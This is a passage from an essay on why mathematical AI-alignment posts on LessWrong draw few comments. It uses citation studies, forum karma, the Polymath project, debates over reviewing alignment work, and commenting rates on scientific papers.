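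Equations in an appendix made no difference to citations. According to *Scientists struggle with mathematical details*, the University of Bristol's press release about the study, Fawcett thought moving some equations to an appendix might be the most pragmatic solution, though he and Higginson would have preferred authors to add more explanation.

The study drew several published replies. Chitnis and Smith (2012), in *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, accepted that papers with equations get fewer citations but blamed readers' lack of mathematical knowledge. One of the replies gives the example of Richard Feynman's popular book on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. A reader can understand the subject without the mathematics but will never be able to work in the field.

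A more damaging objection is that papers with many equations are usually theoretical, and biologists may cite theory less because fewer of them work on it, whatever the notation. Separating the effects of equations and theory would require an independent measure of how theoretical each paper is. The same reply concluded that there was very little evidence that authors could gain citations by removing equations.

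This objection also applies to alignment posts. If Kosoy rewrote an infra-Bayesian post without symbols, it would still be about infra-Bayesianism, and many LessWrong users would still be more interested in AI policy. The study makes it more plausible that notation drives readers away, because even professional scientists cite papers with equations less often, but it can't show how many comments an author would gain by using fewer symbols. Comments also depend more on timing than citations do, because a biologist can find and cite a paper years after publication, whereas most commenters have to find a forum post while it is still easy to see.

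The result for appendices is harder to apply. Kosoy and Appel had already moved their proofs elsewhere but still met five weeks of silence. The definitions alone took readers a lot of work. Feynman's readers suggest that a plain-language version may also be of limited help to authors who want their details reviewed, because it may bring in many more people but most of the newcomers won't be able to check the theorem.

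### How small losses multiply

An example with invented numbers shows how these losses combine. Suppose 2,000 people see the title of a mathematical post and 2,000 see the title of a strategy post. Ten percent open the mathematical post and 15% open the strategy post. Of those readers, 10% follow the mathematical argument to the end and 80% follow the strategic one. In both groups, a fifth of the people who follow the argument have something to add, and a quarter of those post a comment.

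| People who | Mathematical post | Strategy post |
|---|---|---|
| see the title | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| open the post | 200 | 300 |
| follow it to the end | 20 | 240 |
| have something to add | 4 | 48 |
| write a comment | 1 | 12 |

The strategy post can expect twelve times as many comments as the mathematical post, even though people who have followed the mathematical post are just as willing to comment. People are 1.5 times as likely to open the strategy post and, once they have opened it, eight times as likely to follow the argument.

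These are averages, and the number of comments on any one post will vary. If people decide independently whether to comment, the number of comments follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of getting none is *e*^−*m*, where *m* is the expected number. That chance is *e*^−1, or about 37%, for the mathematical post and *e*^−12, or about six in a million, for the strategy post. More than a third of posts like the mathematical one would therefore get no comments, even though they were no worse than those that got one or two.

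Poor visibility on the front page is also more likely to leave the mathematical post with no comments. If a slow start halves both audiences, the expected number of comments on the mathematical post falls to half a comment, with a 61% chance of none. The expected number for the strategy post is still six, with about a 0.25% chance of none. If only 400 people see each post, as might happen to an unknown author, the chance of no comments is 82% for the mathematical post and 9% for the strategy post. With the original audience, if 20% of the people who open the mathematical post can follow it, instead of 10%, its expected number of comments doubles and the chance of none falls from 37% to about 14%.

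Comment counts typically differ much less between LessWrong's tags than in this example, but those figures mostly leave out posts that few people saw, and they include authors' replies. People also comment on mathematical posts without following them to the end. Several commented on the infra-Bayesian physicalism post to say they were lost. The example better describes substantive comments about the mathematics, but nobody has counted those.

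Comments aren't independent either. Suppose half of all mathematical posts slip down the front page early and average 0.25 comments each, while the other half average 1.75. The overall average is still one, but the chance that a post gets none rises from 37% to about 48%. A first comment can also make a second more likely, by moving the post back into Recent Discussion or making it easier to understand. The reader who forgot the infra-Bayesian post said it would have helped if someone had commented with a summary of what they got out of it.

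## What gives a reader something to say

The example that compared two invented posts assumed that a fifth of the people who followed either argument had something to add. That fraction is probably too high for the mathematical post. Someone can follow a proof to the end, be glad it exists, and have nothing to add because the proof is right and leaves them with no questions.

### Why agreement is quiet

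In his 2017 essay *Writing That Provokes Comments*, Raemon says that when he reads a beautiful essay he agrees with, he upvotes it and moves on because he doesn't want to write just "I agree". He noticed six things that do get people to comment. The author can be wrong, or say something controversial. The subject can be one that readers feel qualified to have opinions on, or it can involve social norms and who is breaking them. A few writers are so inspiring that they acquire fans who discuss whatever they publish. The author can also leave readers with an unsolved problem that they care about.

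Raemon meant these as observations about what causes comments, and he warned that a community shaped by them might neglect important work. He had thought about the question for a year and checked the list against the comment counts of his own last few posts, so it is one experienced user's impression. But it helps explain why even a mistake in a technical post may go unanswered. Raemon points out that if someone writes about machine learning where nobody understands it well, being wrong or controversial won't attract comments, because nobody feels confident enough to argue. Readers only have to feel qualified, whether or not they are. Many people feel able to say whether governments would keep to a treaty on AI, but far fewer would publicly say that a lemma in a proof is false.

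A blogger replied that full-fledged theories are bad for getting comments, and that half-formed ideas backed by facts and references do better. Raemon suggested that this is partly because a complete theory is longer, so a reader has to think about more things at once to work out whether it is bad. He also feels much worse criticizing a theory someone is attached to than a half-formed idea. Technical posts tend to be finished when they are published, with the definitions fixed and the theorem proved. A reader who doubts the first definition may have to tell the author that months of work rest on a mistake.

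Commenting norms also differ between sites. One LessWrong user recalled that readers of fan fiction often comment just to mention a line they found funny or a feeling they had, so a widely read story gets comments even if nothing is wrong with it. The user was reluctant to do this on LessWrong for fear of cluttering the feed of recent comments. Such remarks wouldn't be substantive, but authors would learn from them that somebody had read the post.

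Getting no comments is also normal on much of the internet. Another commenter, who used to write about the card game Magic, had learned to expect about one comment per 1,000 page views and thought LessWrong was doing astoundingly well by comparison. At that rate, a post with 200 page views would get no comments about four times out of five.

### Bicycle sheds and fonts

In 1957 the British historian C. Northcote Parkinson described an imaginary committee that approves a nuclear reactor within minutes and then argues at length about a bicycle shed. Few members understand reactors, and the rest would rather keep quiet than show it, but everyone can picture a shed. Parkinson called this the law of triviality, and programmers now call the habit bikeshedding.

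Lizka Vaintrob, who worked on the Effective Altruism Forum, and a colleague applied the idea to karma in a January 2023 post. The forum's readers specialise in different subjects, such as animal welfare or forecasting, but nearly all of them have opinions about the movement itself. Most votes are upvotes, so a post that more people feel able to vote on usually gets more karma. The ten highest-karma posts from 2022 were all about the community, although community posts received less than a third of the year's karma.

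Suppose 600 people vote on a forum and 60 of them are forecasters. If every forecaster upvotes an excellent forecasting post and nobody else does, it gets 60 votes. A community post that only a third of all voters upvote gets 200.

Vaintrob and her colleague imagined an author who posts about a problem with randomised trials and gets some appreciation and perhaps a few questions. The author then writes a quick post about the Forum's font, and everyone has an opinion and the post gets a lot of karma. The author, and others who see this happen repeatedly, may conclude that the community cares more about fonts than about trials.

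In the comments, Vaintrob added a version in which both posts are about the font. She expected "I dislike the font, do you?" to get more engagement than a post citing five studies to argue that the font was bad for people with dyslexia. The subject is equally trivial in both, but fewer people feel able to comment once there are studies to discuss. Conceptual and empirical posts on the same question differ in a similar way, though Vaintrob had not tested her prediction.

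Some users didn't think there was a problem. One argued that high karma is useful because it shows a general reader which posts are likely to be interesting and accessible. If long treatises on niche subjects scored highest, karma would be a worse guide to what most people would enjoy. They added that most readers will never be qualified to judge a niche post. Another user replied that there is no general reader, just many readers with different interests. This user would prefer a front page of ten excellent posts even if only three were relevant to them.

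Vaintrob agreed that karma didn't have to measure importance. She mainly wanted it to help people find the most useful things to read. The objection is a good defence of karma as a guide for readers, but it won't reassure technical authors much. If a score mostly reflects how many people a post appeals to, they can learn very little about their work from a low one.

One user mostly read community posts, which took less energy, but reserved almost all their upvotes for technical posts, to nudge themselves and others towards reading them. This suggests how a technical post can collect karma without comments.

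### After the Forum separated community posts

In early 2023 the Forum's staff moved community posts into their own section lower on the front page and removed discussions of those posts from the list of recent comments. About a month later, they decided to keep the changes. *Design changes and the community section* calls them a "bandaid" on broader problems, but an effective one. Of 45 people who answered a survey, 73% rated the change 5 or higher on a scale from 1 to 7.

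Community posts were still pretty consistently the most viewed, and engagement with them did not seem to have fallen significantly relative to other posts. The discussion of one magazine article about the movement had 159 comments. Vaintrob later thought the section probably had reduced engagement with community posts, but there was also less big news to discuss by then. The staff had not shown the old and new layouts to randomly chosen groups, so they couldn't separate the two effects. They also don't seem to have published whether technical posts got more comments. Moving popular posts out of the way may free up some of a reader's time, but it doesn't help them judge a proof.

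The staff had already tried giving specialists their own places to talk. In October 2022 they began testing subforums, which eventually covered effective giving, bioethics, software development, and forecasting. They hoped a smaller audience would encourage informal discussion, but few people used the subforums, and most of what appeared there was also posted to the front page. The whole site had slightly under 10,000 monthly users, of whom perhaps 1,000 to 3,000 posted or commented. The staff closed the subforums within months. They thought discussions might have died out because people had no particular reason to come back.

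Sarah Cheng, who ran the Forum for about two years, wrote in *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026) that drama was the biggest driver of engagement and also led to the lowest-quality comment sections. Engagement declined after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors, and she was surprised by how little her team's technical changes seemed to help. Cheng had access to the site's engagement figures, so her view carries more weight than an ordinary user's, though she didn't give numbers to support it.

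### Quick posts and laborious posts

The writer eukaryote coached participants in the November 2025 residential writing programme. Posts that some of them had rushed out before the midnight deadline reached the front page of Hacker News, while the careful research they had meant to write for years went mostly unread.

eukaryote borrowed an explanation from an artist's essay on why people prefer doodles to finished works. A quick post tends to be short and casual, to make a bold claim, and to be about something that happened to catch the writer's eye, which may well catch other people's too. A laborious post is more likely to be long, formal, carefully balanced, and about a subject that few people follow. The two also demand different amounts of background knowledge. Someone who has just learned a surprising fact explains it at about the level of most readers. An expert who has spoken only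 to other software engineers for eight months may no longer notice which terms need explaining.

If this is right, effort itself does no harm, and a laborious post without those features should do well. The counterexamples in the comments mostly fit this explanation. One commenter worked hard on a summary of a book about psychotherapy, which got 336 karma, and on two other long explanations, which got 295 and 241. They wrote all three specifically for LessWrong readers. Their laborious post on a narrow point about genetic fitness got 57, while a quick one about bad vibes got 163. eukaryote's essay on the evolution of trees was popular with people who had probably never cared about the subject. Another commenter disagreed, saying that their most researched posts were nearly always their most popular.

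One author spent about a month of full-time work on two LessWrong posts about social status, which got 71 and 36 karma. Three posts that took the same author a few hours each got 57, 60 and 121. The author thought that a month's work tends to fill a post with boring technical details, while a few hours' work produces stories, rants and wild speculation.

These examples use karma as the measure, and a popular post doesn't necessarily start a discussion. They also leave out the benefits of reaching one particular reader. In 2017 eukaryote summarised an 83-page report on biosecurity, and very few people seemed to care. But a major funder of biosecurity work later told eukaryote at an event how useful the summary had been.

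### How replies multiply

Once somebody has commented on a post, other people can reply to the comment without having anything to say about the post itself. Suppose that a post gets *n* opening comments and that each comment, at any depth, draws *r* further replies on average. The opening comments draw *nr* replies, those draw *nr*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is

*n*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *n* / (1 − *r*)

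The expected number of comments was 12 for the invented strategy post and one for the mathematical post. If these are opening comments, and *r* is 0.6 for the strategy post and 0.2 for the mathematical one, the expected totals are 30 and 1.25. The strategy post's lead therefore grows from 12 times as many opening comments to 24 times as many comments in total.

One reason for *r* to be lower under a mathematical post is that fewer people are able to reply. In *Emergence of online communities*, Dover and Kelman (2017) modelled discussions on seven large platforms using the chance that a given member replies to a given message. In the simplest case, *r* is that chance multiplied by the number of members. On the platform they studied most closely, the chance was most often about 0.04, so *r* would be 0.6 with 15 people able to reply and 0.2 with five. The model predicts that discussions become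 self-sustaining at about 25 members, where *r* reaches 1, and activity on that platform rose sharply at around 20. Dover and Kelman couldn't show that size caused the rise, and they studied whole communities, not the readers of single posts. Still, if only a few people can follow a subject, conversations about it will probably be rarer and shorter.

*Modelling structure and predicting dynamics of discussion threads in online boards* (Medvedev, Delvenne and Lambiotte, 2018) analysed about 1.4 billion Reddit comments. It calculated the average number of replies per comment, *r*, as one minus the ratio of opening comments to all comments. This is the same formula rearranged, so it is true of any finished thread. It is useful for prediction only if similar threads have a similar *r* and *r* stays roughly constant as a thread gets deeper. The Reddit data support the second condition, because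 the pattern of replies didn't appear to change with a comment's depth. But Dover and Kelman got their best fit by assuming that people reply less as a discussion deepens, which would make the formula overestimate long threads.

Under the formula, a difference in *r* alone could account for the whole gap in comments between typical LessWrong posts on regulation and agent foundations. Among posts with at least 20 karma, the median was 9 comments for regulation and 6 for agent foundations. If *r* were 0.5 for regulation and 0.25 for agent foundations, both would have 4.5 opening comments. Nobody seems to have measured *r* for either tag, and it may be higher than 0.25 for mathematical posts, because their authors can add many replies of their own, as Kosoy and Appel did.

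The longest threads are even more sensitive to *r*. Twelve opening comments lead to a total of 30 if *r* is 0.6, 60 if it is 0.8, and 120 if it is 0.9. One post can therefore get four times as many comments as another even if the same number of people responded to each directly.

An author who wants a detailed review needs people to raise different points, and a long exchange between two people may raise only one. Comment totals therefore overstate how much more useful feedback strategy posts get than technical ones. Ignoring all replies wouldn't correct this, because replies can be useful too, as when Kosoy noticed a possible simplification of her theory while answering a reader. In the invented example, the strategy post has far more comments even without replies.

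### Eight hundred comments on a theorem

The success of the first Polymath project suggests that mathematics itself doesn't keep people from commenting. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, asked on his blog whether large numbers of people could do mathematics together in public. He then invited anyone to help him find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem.

One way to picture the theorem is as tic-tac-toe on a board that is three cells wide in every dimension. For any fraction of the cells, such as 1%, filling that many must complete a line if the board has enough dimensions. Mathematicians already had a proof for boards of any width, but it relied on difficult methods from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over long periods. Gowers wanted a proof that used only combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, and began with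 the three-cell case.

The first comment took seven hours to arrive, according to Prospect's *Go figure*. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009) names the first three people to reply as Jozsef Solymosi, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia; Jason Dyer, a high school teacher in Arizona; and Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians. The project found a solution in 37 days. By then, Science News reported in *Mathematics by collaboration*, 27 people had written more than 800 comments and proved the theorem for boards of every width. The comments ran to about 170,000 words.

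The Polymath project drew 800 comments, while no agent foundations post on LessWrong has had more than 60, so people will discuss mathematics at far greater length than they usually do there. But those 800 comments came from 27 people, about 30 each, and few of them kept going. Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, counted 23 people who had made notable mathematical contributions after seven weeks. Gowers had expected dozens of contributors, but the number settled down to "a handful, all of whom I knew personally".

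Gowers made it easy for readers to have something to say. He posted an open problem, so they could suggest a next step, whereas someone who posts a finished proof mostly needs readers to look for mistakes. The rules allowed comments to be tentative, incomplete or even incorrect. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) quotes another rule, that an ideal comment should represent a "quantum of progress". *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) notes that the rules also discouraged people from working extensively on their own without discussing the work on the blog. Participants therefore posted half-formed ideas, which mathematicians normally keep to themselves until they have checked them. Raemon later found that such ideas were very good at drawing replies.

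The project had other advantages that few alignment authors share. Gowers and Tao had both won the Fields Medal, and one participant thought their fame and influence had mostly sustained the project. Everyone also agreed on what they were trying to prove. In alignment research, people often disagree about whether a definition captures the right idea, and a proof can't settle that.

Later Polymath projects varied widely in activity and success. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, by Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, compares them with "mini-polymaths", which used the same format for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Dozens of people took part in both. The mini-polymaths all solved their problems, and their commenting was less concentrated among a few participants than in the research projects. The format and many of the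 participants were the same, so the difficulty of the problems probably explains a good part of the difference.

Tao similarly says in *Strength in numbers* (2014) that open collaboration works better on problems that many mathematicians can understand and care about, that split into independent parts, and that are largely within reach of known techniques. He adds that projects that seemed to need a genuinely new idea had not been very successful. *CrowdMath* (2026) describes the problems in that annual programme, which was inspired by Polymath, as original and unsolved but selected to be approachable.

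Gowers had hoped that many people would make small contributions, but he later decided he had overlooked that "even to make a small contribution one must understand the big picture". Michael Nielsen, a physicist who hosted the project's wiki, agreed in *On scaling up the Polymath project* that the work was hard to follow without reading much of the earlier discussion. In open-source software, by contrast, a newcomer can often fix a bug after reading a small part of the code. Checking one lemma in an infra-Bayesian post is more like contributing to Polymath than fixing a bug, because the lemma may depend on definitions from several earlier posts.

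## Why people able to check the work rarely comment in public

Some readers work on the same theory or a related one, so they already know the definitions a lemma depends on. Others run similar experiments for a living. Many of these people give other researchers detailed criticism, but usually in private.

### The debate over a review process

While LessWrong users were picking the best posts of 2021, Oliver Habryka encouraged people to review the alignment posts. He wrote that many people in the field wished it had more of a review process, and mentioned Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. Shah replied that his opinion was mixed. He had often complained that alignment work was conceptually confused, or that authors stated points without arguing for them. But he thought reviewers would have to reason better than the authors to fix this, and he didn't expect them to. He imagined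 them repeating familiar disagreements about whether the work was worth doing at all, but he usually finds reviews useful when they discuss the details.

Another commenter proposed reviews in two parts, one on the work's importance and one on details such as flaws in the method. The commenter had the impression that academic referees do both, while forum discussions contain a lot about importance and not much about details.

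Shah answered that referees focus mostly on the details. They usually judge importance by checking that a paper addresses a problem the field already recognises and adds something new. Alignment researchers have no such agreed set of problems. Shah thought everyone would agree on a piece's value only within a single school of thought, although people who disputed its value might still accept its technical claims. A reader who considers a whole approach a dead end has little reason to check the details of work based on it.

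He also doubted that forum users could check the work, because their comments didn't seem to engage very well with details and typical commenters didn't seem to know enough machine learning to judge a paper in the field. His remark about machine learning applies to empirical work and leaves open whether the forums have enough readers who can check proofs.

One user objected that reviewers can help without reasoning better than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose an author finds 80% of her errors before posting, and a less careful reviewer would find 50%. If the two overlook things independently, the reviewer still finds half the errors the author missed. If they learned the subject from the same people and have the same blind spots, the reviewer may find almost none. Shah conceded that he had overstated his point, but he still didn't expect reviewers to catch problems.

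Reviewers from a different school of thought should have different blind spots, but they may not know the subject well enough to use this advantage. The commenter who proposed the two-part review worried that a researcher in agent foundations might not be very good at criticising the details of an interpretability paper, though outsiders might catch certain errors more easily.

A member of the LessWrong team found Shah's position self-defeating. Shah and Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher who shared his doubts, presumably thought they reasoned better than the writers who frustrated them, so they could write adequate reviews themselves. The team member guessed that they were too busy and didn't expect the reviews to achieve much. Shah partly agreed. But he had written several technical reviews in forum comments over the previous six months or so, and had assessed specific claims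 in many other comments. He suspected that these were worth little to anyone except the people who wrote the posts.

The research he was more optimistic about mostly appeared in papers, and he gave the authors feedback privately. He said making it public would take "maybe 10x more work", because he would have to write for people with wildly different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard, as he thought he should. His posted technical reviews mostly avoided the first difficulty because he wrote them for particular people whose views he already knew something about.

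Seb Farquhar, a machine-learning researcher, doubted the argument he had heard that nothing needed fixing because alignment researchers were already great at sending drafts to their peers and the Forum was also good for feedback. Careful criticism takes effort, so people give too little of it. Authors also ask for too little, because it is hard to use and uncomfortable to receive from someone who thinks differently. He especially worried that researchers would form cliques that feel good about their own work and don't engage with anyone else's concerns.

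Neither Shah nor Farquhar had data, and both could be right. Private feedback can be detailed and still come mostly from people who share the author's assumptions. Authors who rely on it would have trouble noticing this, because they don't ask the critics who would object to those assumptions.

### Who pays for a public review

The Alignment Journal, a new venue that pays its reviewers, describes peer review as "a crucial public good". Economists use the term for something that many people can benefit from without paying, such as a lighthouse. People tend to provide too little of such goods, because whoever provides them bears the cost and gets only a small part of the benefit.

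Suppose a private review takes one hour and a public one takes ten. The factor of ten comes from Shah, and the other numbers in this example are invented. Either review saves the author eight hours of work on a flawed idea and earns the reviewer goodwill worth two hours. The public review also saves 100 readers 15 minutes each.

| Hours | Private review | Public review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the reviewer | 1 | 10 |
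| Benefit to the reviewer | 2 | 2 |
| Benefit to the author | 8 | 8 |
| Benefit to other readers | 0 | 25 |
| Net result for the reviewer | +1 | −8 |
| Net result for everyone | +9 | +25 |

The public review has a much larger total benefit than a private note to the author, but writing the review leaves the reviewer eight hours worse off, while sending the note leaves them one hour better off.

If Shah is right to suspect that his reviews helped few people besides the authors, the result changes. Making a review public takes nine extra hours, so if it saves each reader it helps a quarter of an hour, it has to help at least 36 readers to be worthwhile. A demanding mathematical post may not have 36 readers who follow the argument. But people who can't follow a proof might benefit most from a review, since they could use it to decide whether to rely on the theorem. The case for public review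 is therefore strongest when many people want to use a result that few can check.

More qualified readers don't necessarily mean more reviews. Suppose *N* people could each write a review at cost *c*, and each would gain *b* from reading one, whoever wrote it, with *b* larger than *c*. Each would rather write the review than see none, but would prefer somebody else to write it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If everyone stays silent with the same probability *q*, a person is indifferent between writing and waiting when

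*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1))

This gives *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*, and the chance that nobody writes is *q*^*N*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)). When a review is worth twice the effort of writing it, that chance is 25% with two qualified readers and about 46% with ten. A private request avoids the problem, because the person who gets it knows the author is waiting for them.

A reviewer can benefit more than the table shows. In *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019), Wei Dai, an independent researcher and long-standing LessWrong user, wrote that his best ideas had come from taking part in forums and mailing lists, and that he had gained some recognition from it. But when people asked what he did, he was embarrassed to say that he mostly commented on other people's posts. A researcher who needs publications for a job or a grant has even less reason to spend ten hours on a comment.

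### Drafts in private documents

Dai wrote in *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs* that the AI safety drafts he was invited to comment on in Google Docs quickly attracted discussion, often with about ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post. Some comments came from people who almost never took part in public. Some only corrected typos, but many were substantial. He thought keeping this discussion private was wasteful, because authors left many of the ideas out of the final version and the public never saw them.

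The answers he got suggest that being invited matters more than the software. Readers like being able to comment on a particular line, but an invited reader also knows that the author wants their opinion specifically. One user who preferred private drafts explained that authors can pick the critics most likely to improve the work and implicitly promise to take their criticism seriously. On a public post, the user added, authors have no obligation to answer every comment. An embarrassing mistake in a private draft also doesn't stay on the internet for good.

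Commenters can also be less careful in private. One said that polishing a comment for a public forum took three to five times as long, which often removed the motivation to write it. People who knew the commenter well wouldn't read too much into a loose remark about what AI systems might do, but in public the commenter felt the need to add tedious qualifications. Shah's estimate was higher, perhaps because he was thinking of whole reviews.

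Dai found the documents more stressful than public comments because he worried that people would stop inviting him if he made a dumb comment. He got into a couple of important drafts only because he found out about them by accident and asked. Anyone without the right contacts misses these discussions. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a later post about work that should stay confidential, also describes researchers passing documents around informal networks and says this is hard to scale safely.

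People who comment on a draft could copy their best remarks into the public thread once the post appears. Dai's correspondents discussed this, and one replied that people don't do it. A published post with no comments may therefore have had dozens as a draft. Readers can't tell such a post from one that nobody has checked unless the author mentions the earlier feedback.

### Votes and replies from one outlook

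At a 2019 research retreat, Dai found that the vast majority of the alignment researchers there didn't post or comment on the forums, or did so much less than he would have liked. He didn't get a chance to ask them why, so he listed his guesses in *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*. Some were about feelings, such as getting harsh criticism, seeming to lose a debate because the other person has more upvotes, or being ignored when someone stops replying. Others were about effort, since writing takes longer than talking and replies arrive late. He later added the risk of leaving a public record of being wrong.

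He also thought these disincentives would be hard to remove because people differ in how much they mind criticism and downvotes. Disincentives strong enough to discourage poor contributions from thick-skinned users will also discourage some good ones from sensitive users.

Several people then gave their own reasons. One found that conversations in person added more value per minute. Quick comments would save time but contain mistakes that people forgive in conversation but not in writing. Another didn't want votes to pull their research taste towards that of the average LessWrong user, and disliked the Forum's separate membership and scores, which they thought marked some users as officially approved experts. A third said it was hard to trust a large, unknown audience not to vote and comment badly in ways that would "tax your future attention".

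Shah's main reason was that few people on the forums shared his outlook. He loosely described the more common outlook, which he called "viewpoint X". People who hold it focus on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. They want every idea to connect by logical steps to a full solution, and they prefer precision to methods that tolerate errors. Like security engineers, they look for ways a system could fail. Shah didn't reject all of this, but he expected that he probably wouldn't find criticism from someone focused on precision and utility functions useful, and that he would feel obliged to answer it anyway.

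He saw the outlook in votes, posts and replies. He had published a three-chapter series on value learning, the problem of getting an AI system to learn what people want. His main point was in the third chapter, and he wrote the first two to prepare readers who held viewpoint X. The third chapter got fewer upvotes than most of the material in the first two. He classed all of the last 20 or so Alignment Forum posts, excluding newsletters and a retrospective, as coming from viewpoint X, and he couldn't really remember any comments from outside it.

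The votes on the series are weak evidence, because readers tend to drop out of any long series before the last chapter. But the posts on misspecification, in the first chapter, also got fewer votes than the rest of that chapter, which is harder to explain by readers dropping out. His count of recent posts depends on a category that he had just invented and declined to define precisely. Still, his explanation for his own silence doesn't depend on the category being exact. He could already talk to people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, many of whom shared his viewpoint or at least understood it well.

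Shah also gave an example of how slow public discussion can be. He and Alex Turner were arguing in the comments of a post about impact measures, which are meant to stop an AI system from having large unintended effects on the world. They switched to private messages and, by Shah's estimate, came to understand each other about five times faster, mainly because they could reply at once. They could also make assertions without explaining them and return only to the ones they disagreed about, whereas in a comment they would have felt they had to justify each one. Shah later posted a summary, but doubted that even he would understand the original messages in two months.

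One participant found that talking about a technical subject took more time and energy than writing about it. The participant suspected that people who like to write out their thoughts alone had stayed on the forums and that the others had left. Many good reviewers may be among those who left.

Most of these reasons apply to strategy posts too. One LessWrong user who writes strategy posts reported little engagement from people who worked on strategy professionally. Another user replied that these people were under no particular pressure to use the forum and that, at an organisation such as OpenAI, they would have plenty of colleagues who could give quick feedback. Experts may therefore be missing from both kinds of thread, but other readers can more easily give the missing feedback on a strategy post than on a proof.

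### Public comments on scientific papers

Many journals let scientists comment publicly on papers, but scientists do so far less often than people comment on LessWrong. *'No comment'?* (Wakeling, Willett and colleagues, 2019) analysed all the comments on 206,996 articles published between 2003 and 2016 by the Public Library of Science (PLOS), a nonprofit publisher. Only 7.4% of the articles had a comment, or 5.2% excluding comments from the publisher's own accounts. There was about one comment for every ten articles, compared with a mean of 19.7 per post on LessWrong. About 95% of PLOS articles had no comments from readers or authors, compared with 36% of posts with the infra-Bayesianism tag.

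Commenting also became rarer. In 2007, the year after the journal *PLOS ONE* started, 29.5% of its articles got a comment, compared with 3.3% of articles from 2015. Three-quarters of commenters left only one comment. Few comments led to a discussion. Excluding the publisher's accounts, 23.5% of comments were replies, or about 0.24 replies per comment, which is close to the rate in the earlier invented example of a mathematical post.

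Even these figures overstate how much feedback the articles got. Wakeling and colleagues read a sample of 2,888 comments and estimated that only 3.5% of all articles had a comment about the research itself. Other comments dealt with matters such as corrections or media coverage. One article had 46 comments, all from its author, correcting the order of the references. The most discussed article had 206 comments, largely because it mentioned "the Creator", and the journal eventually retracted it.

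*PLOS ONE* publishes any technically sound paper and lets readers decide which ones matter. But of the sampled comments that discussed an article's content, 65.2% addressed whether the work was sound and only 13.6% whether it was significant. People in the alignment debate complained of the reverse. One explanation is that a paper's readers mostly accept the aims of their field, while alignment researchers are still arguing about theirs. Nobody seems to have classified forum comments in the same way, so the contrast compares a careful count with a few people's impressions.

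Preprints, which researchers post before peer review, are closer to forum posts. *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints* (Carneiro, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) found that 7.3% of 52,736 biomedical preprints from 2020 had a comment after an average of seven and a half months. The median comment in the sample was 43 words long. Among comments by outsiders about a preprint's content, 61.7% included a criticism, correction or suggestion, so the few people who commented often said something useful. Much of the sample concerned COVID-19, which attracted unusual attention that year.

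*Analysis of single comments left for bioRxiv preprints till September 2019* covers 1,983 preprints with exactly one comment. The preprints' own authors wrote 31% of these comments. Of the rest, more contained praise (42%) than criticism (17%), and 12% were full reviews, with a median length of 397 words.

In 2006 *Nature* let authors post submitted papers online for open comment before it decided whether to publish them. Of the 71 papers, 33 got no comments and the other 38 got 92 in total. Science News' *Peer Review under the Microscope* reported that authors had a clear reason to take part, since praise might help them get published and criticism might improve the paper, but that it was less clear why anyone would comment. *Nature*'s editors concluded that researchers were too busy and had too little career incentive to criticise their peers' work in public.

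In 2013, the US National Institutes of Health opened a larger experiment, PubMed Commons, which let published researchers comment on any article in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. By 2018 they had commented on only 6,000 of its 28 million articles, though the index includes decades of papers that few people still read, which makes the proportion look worse than it should. Farabough (2021) counted 7,629 comments from 1,551 people, about five each. The agency decided that this level of use didn't justify further investment, especially since people could comment elsewhere.

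PubMed Commons required commenters to use their names. The biologist Mike Tatham, commenting on NCBI's closure notice, *PubMed Commons to be Discontinued* (2018), wrote that criticising a paper under one's own name took some bravery, because the scientist being criticised may later review the critic's papers or funding applications. He said many papers in his field went unchallenged in public although the community knew they were flawed. *RIP PubMed commons* (Jefferson and Doshi, 2018) relays a similar explanation from PubPeer, a rival site that allows anonymous comments and had much more success.

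Anonymous reviewers take less risk, but they do the same work and lose much of the reward because they get no public credit. LessWrong has always allowed pseudonyms, and Shah kept his feedback private mainly because of time and readability, so anonymity would probably not have changed his mind.

*A Study of Commenting on PLOS Articles* (Wakeling, Pinfield and Willett, 2019) suggested that academics, particularly junior ones, are uncomfortable criticising work in public and are used to discussing papers in staff rooms, in group meetings and at conferences. It also suggested that articles are more likely to get comments in journals with a community of regular readers. *PLOS Medicine* and *PLOS Biology* had comments on about 10% of their articles, twice the rate of the much larger and broader *PLOS ONE*. In a reply, a PLOS representative agreed that a sense of community had been missing, and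 added that researchers hadn't been ready for the idea and that comments after publication probably come too late.

LessWrong has a strong community, and authors there post while they can still change their minds. On this account, its users should comment more than journal readers, and they comment far more. Compared with research papers, a technical post with three comments is unusually well discussed, and the strategy threads with a hundred are the exception. But peer reviewers were assigned to check even the PLOS articles that got no comments, whereas a forum post without comments may have had no such reader. For a mathematical result, that difference matters more than the number of comments.

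### Where researchers exchange feedback now

Dai suggested that the LessWrong team survey researchers about why they stay away, but nobody seems to have published such a survey. Most of the detailed accounts date from 2019 to 2023, and more recent evidence is scattered. In August 2026, Shapira mentioned in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that Turner, who had moved his argument with Shah into private messages, became one of LessWrong's highest-karma users and then left the site.

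Other experts still comment in public. *evhub's Shortform*, a page of short notes by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has received 324 comments since 2022, counting the notes themselves and his own replies. The other commenters include Yudkowsky, Kosoy, Nanda, Shlegeris and Dai. So well-known researchers do argue in public when the format is informal and they can answer in a few sentences. That fits what people said about the effort polishing takes, though Hubinger's position at a leading AI company must also attract replies, and an active page of short notes doesn't show that anyone is checking proofs.

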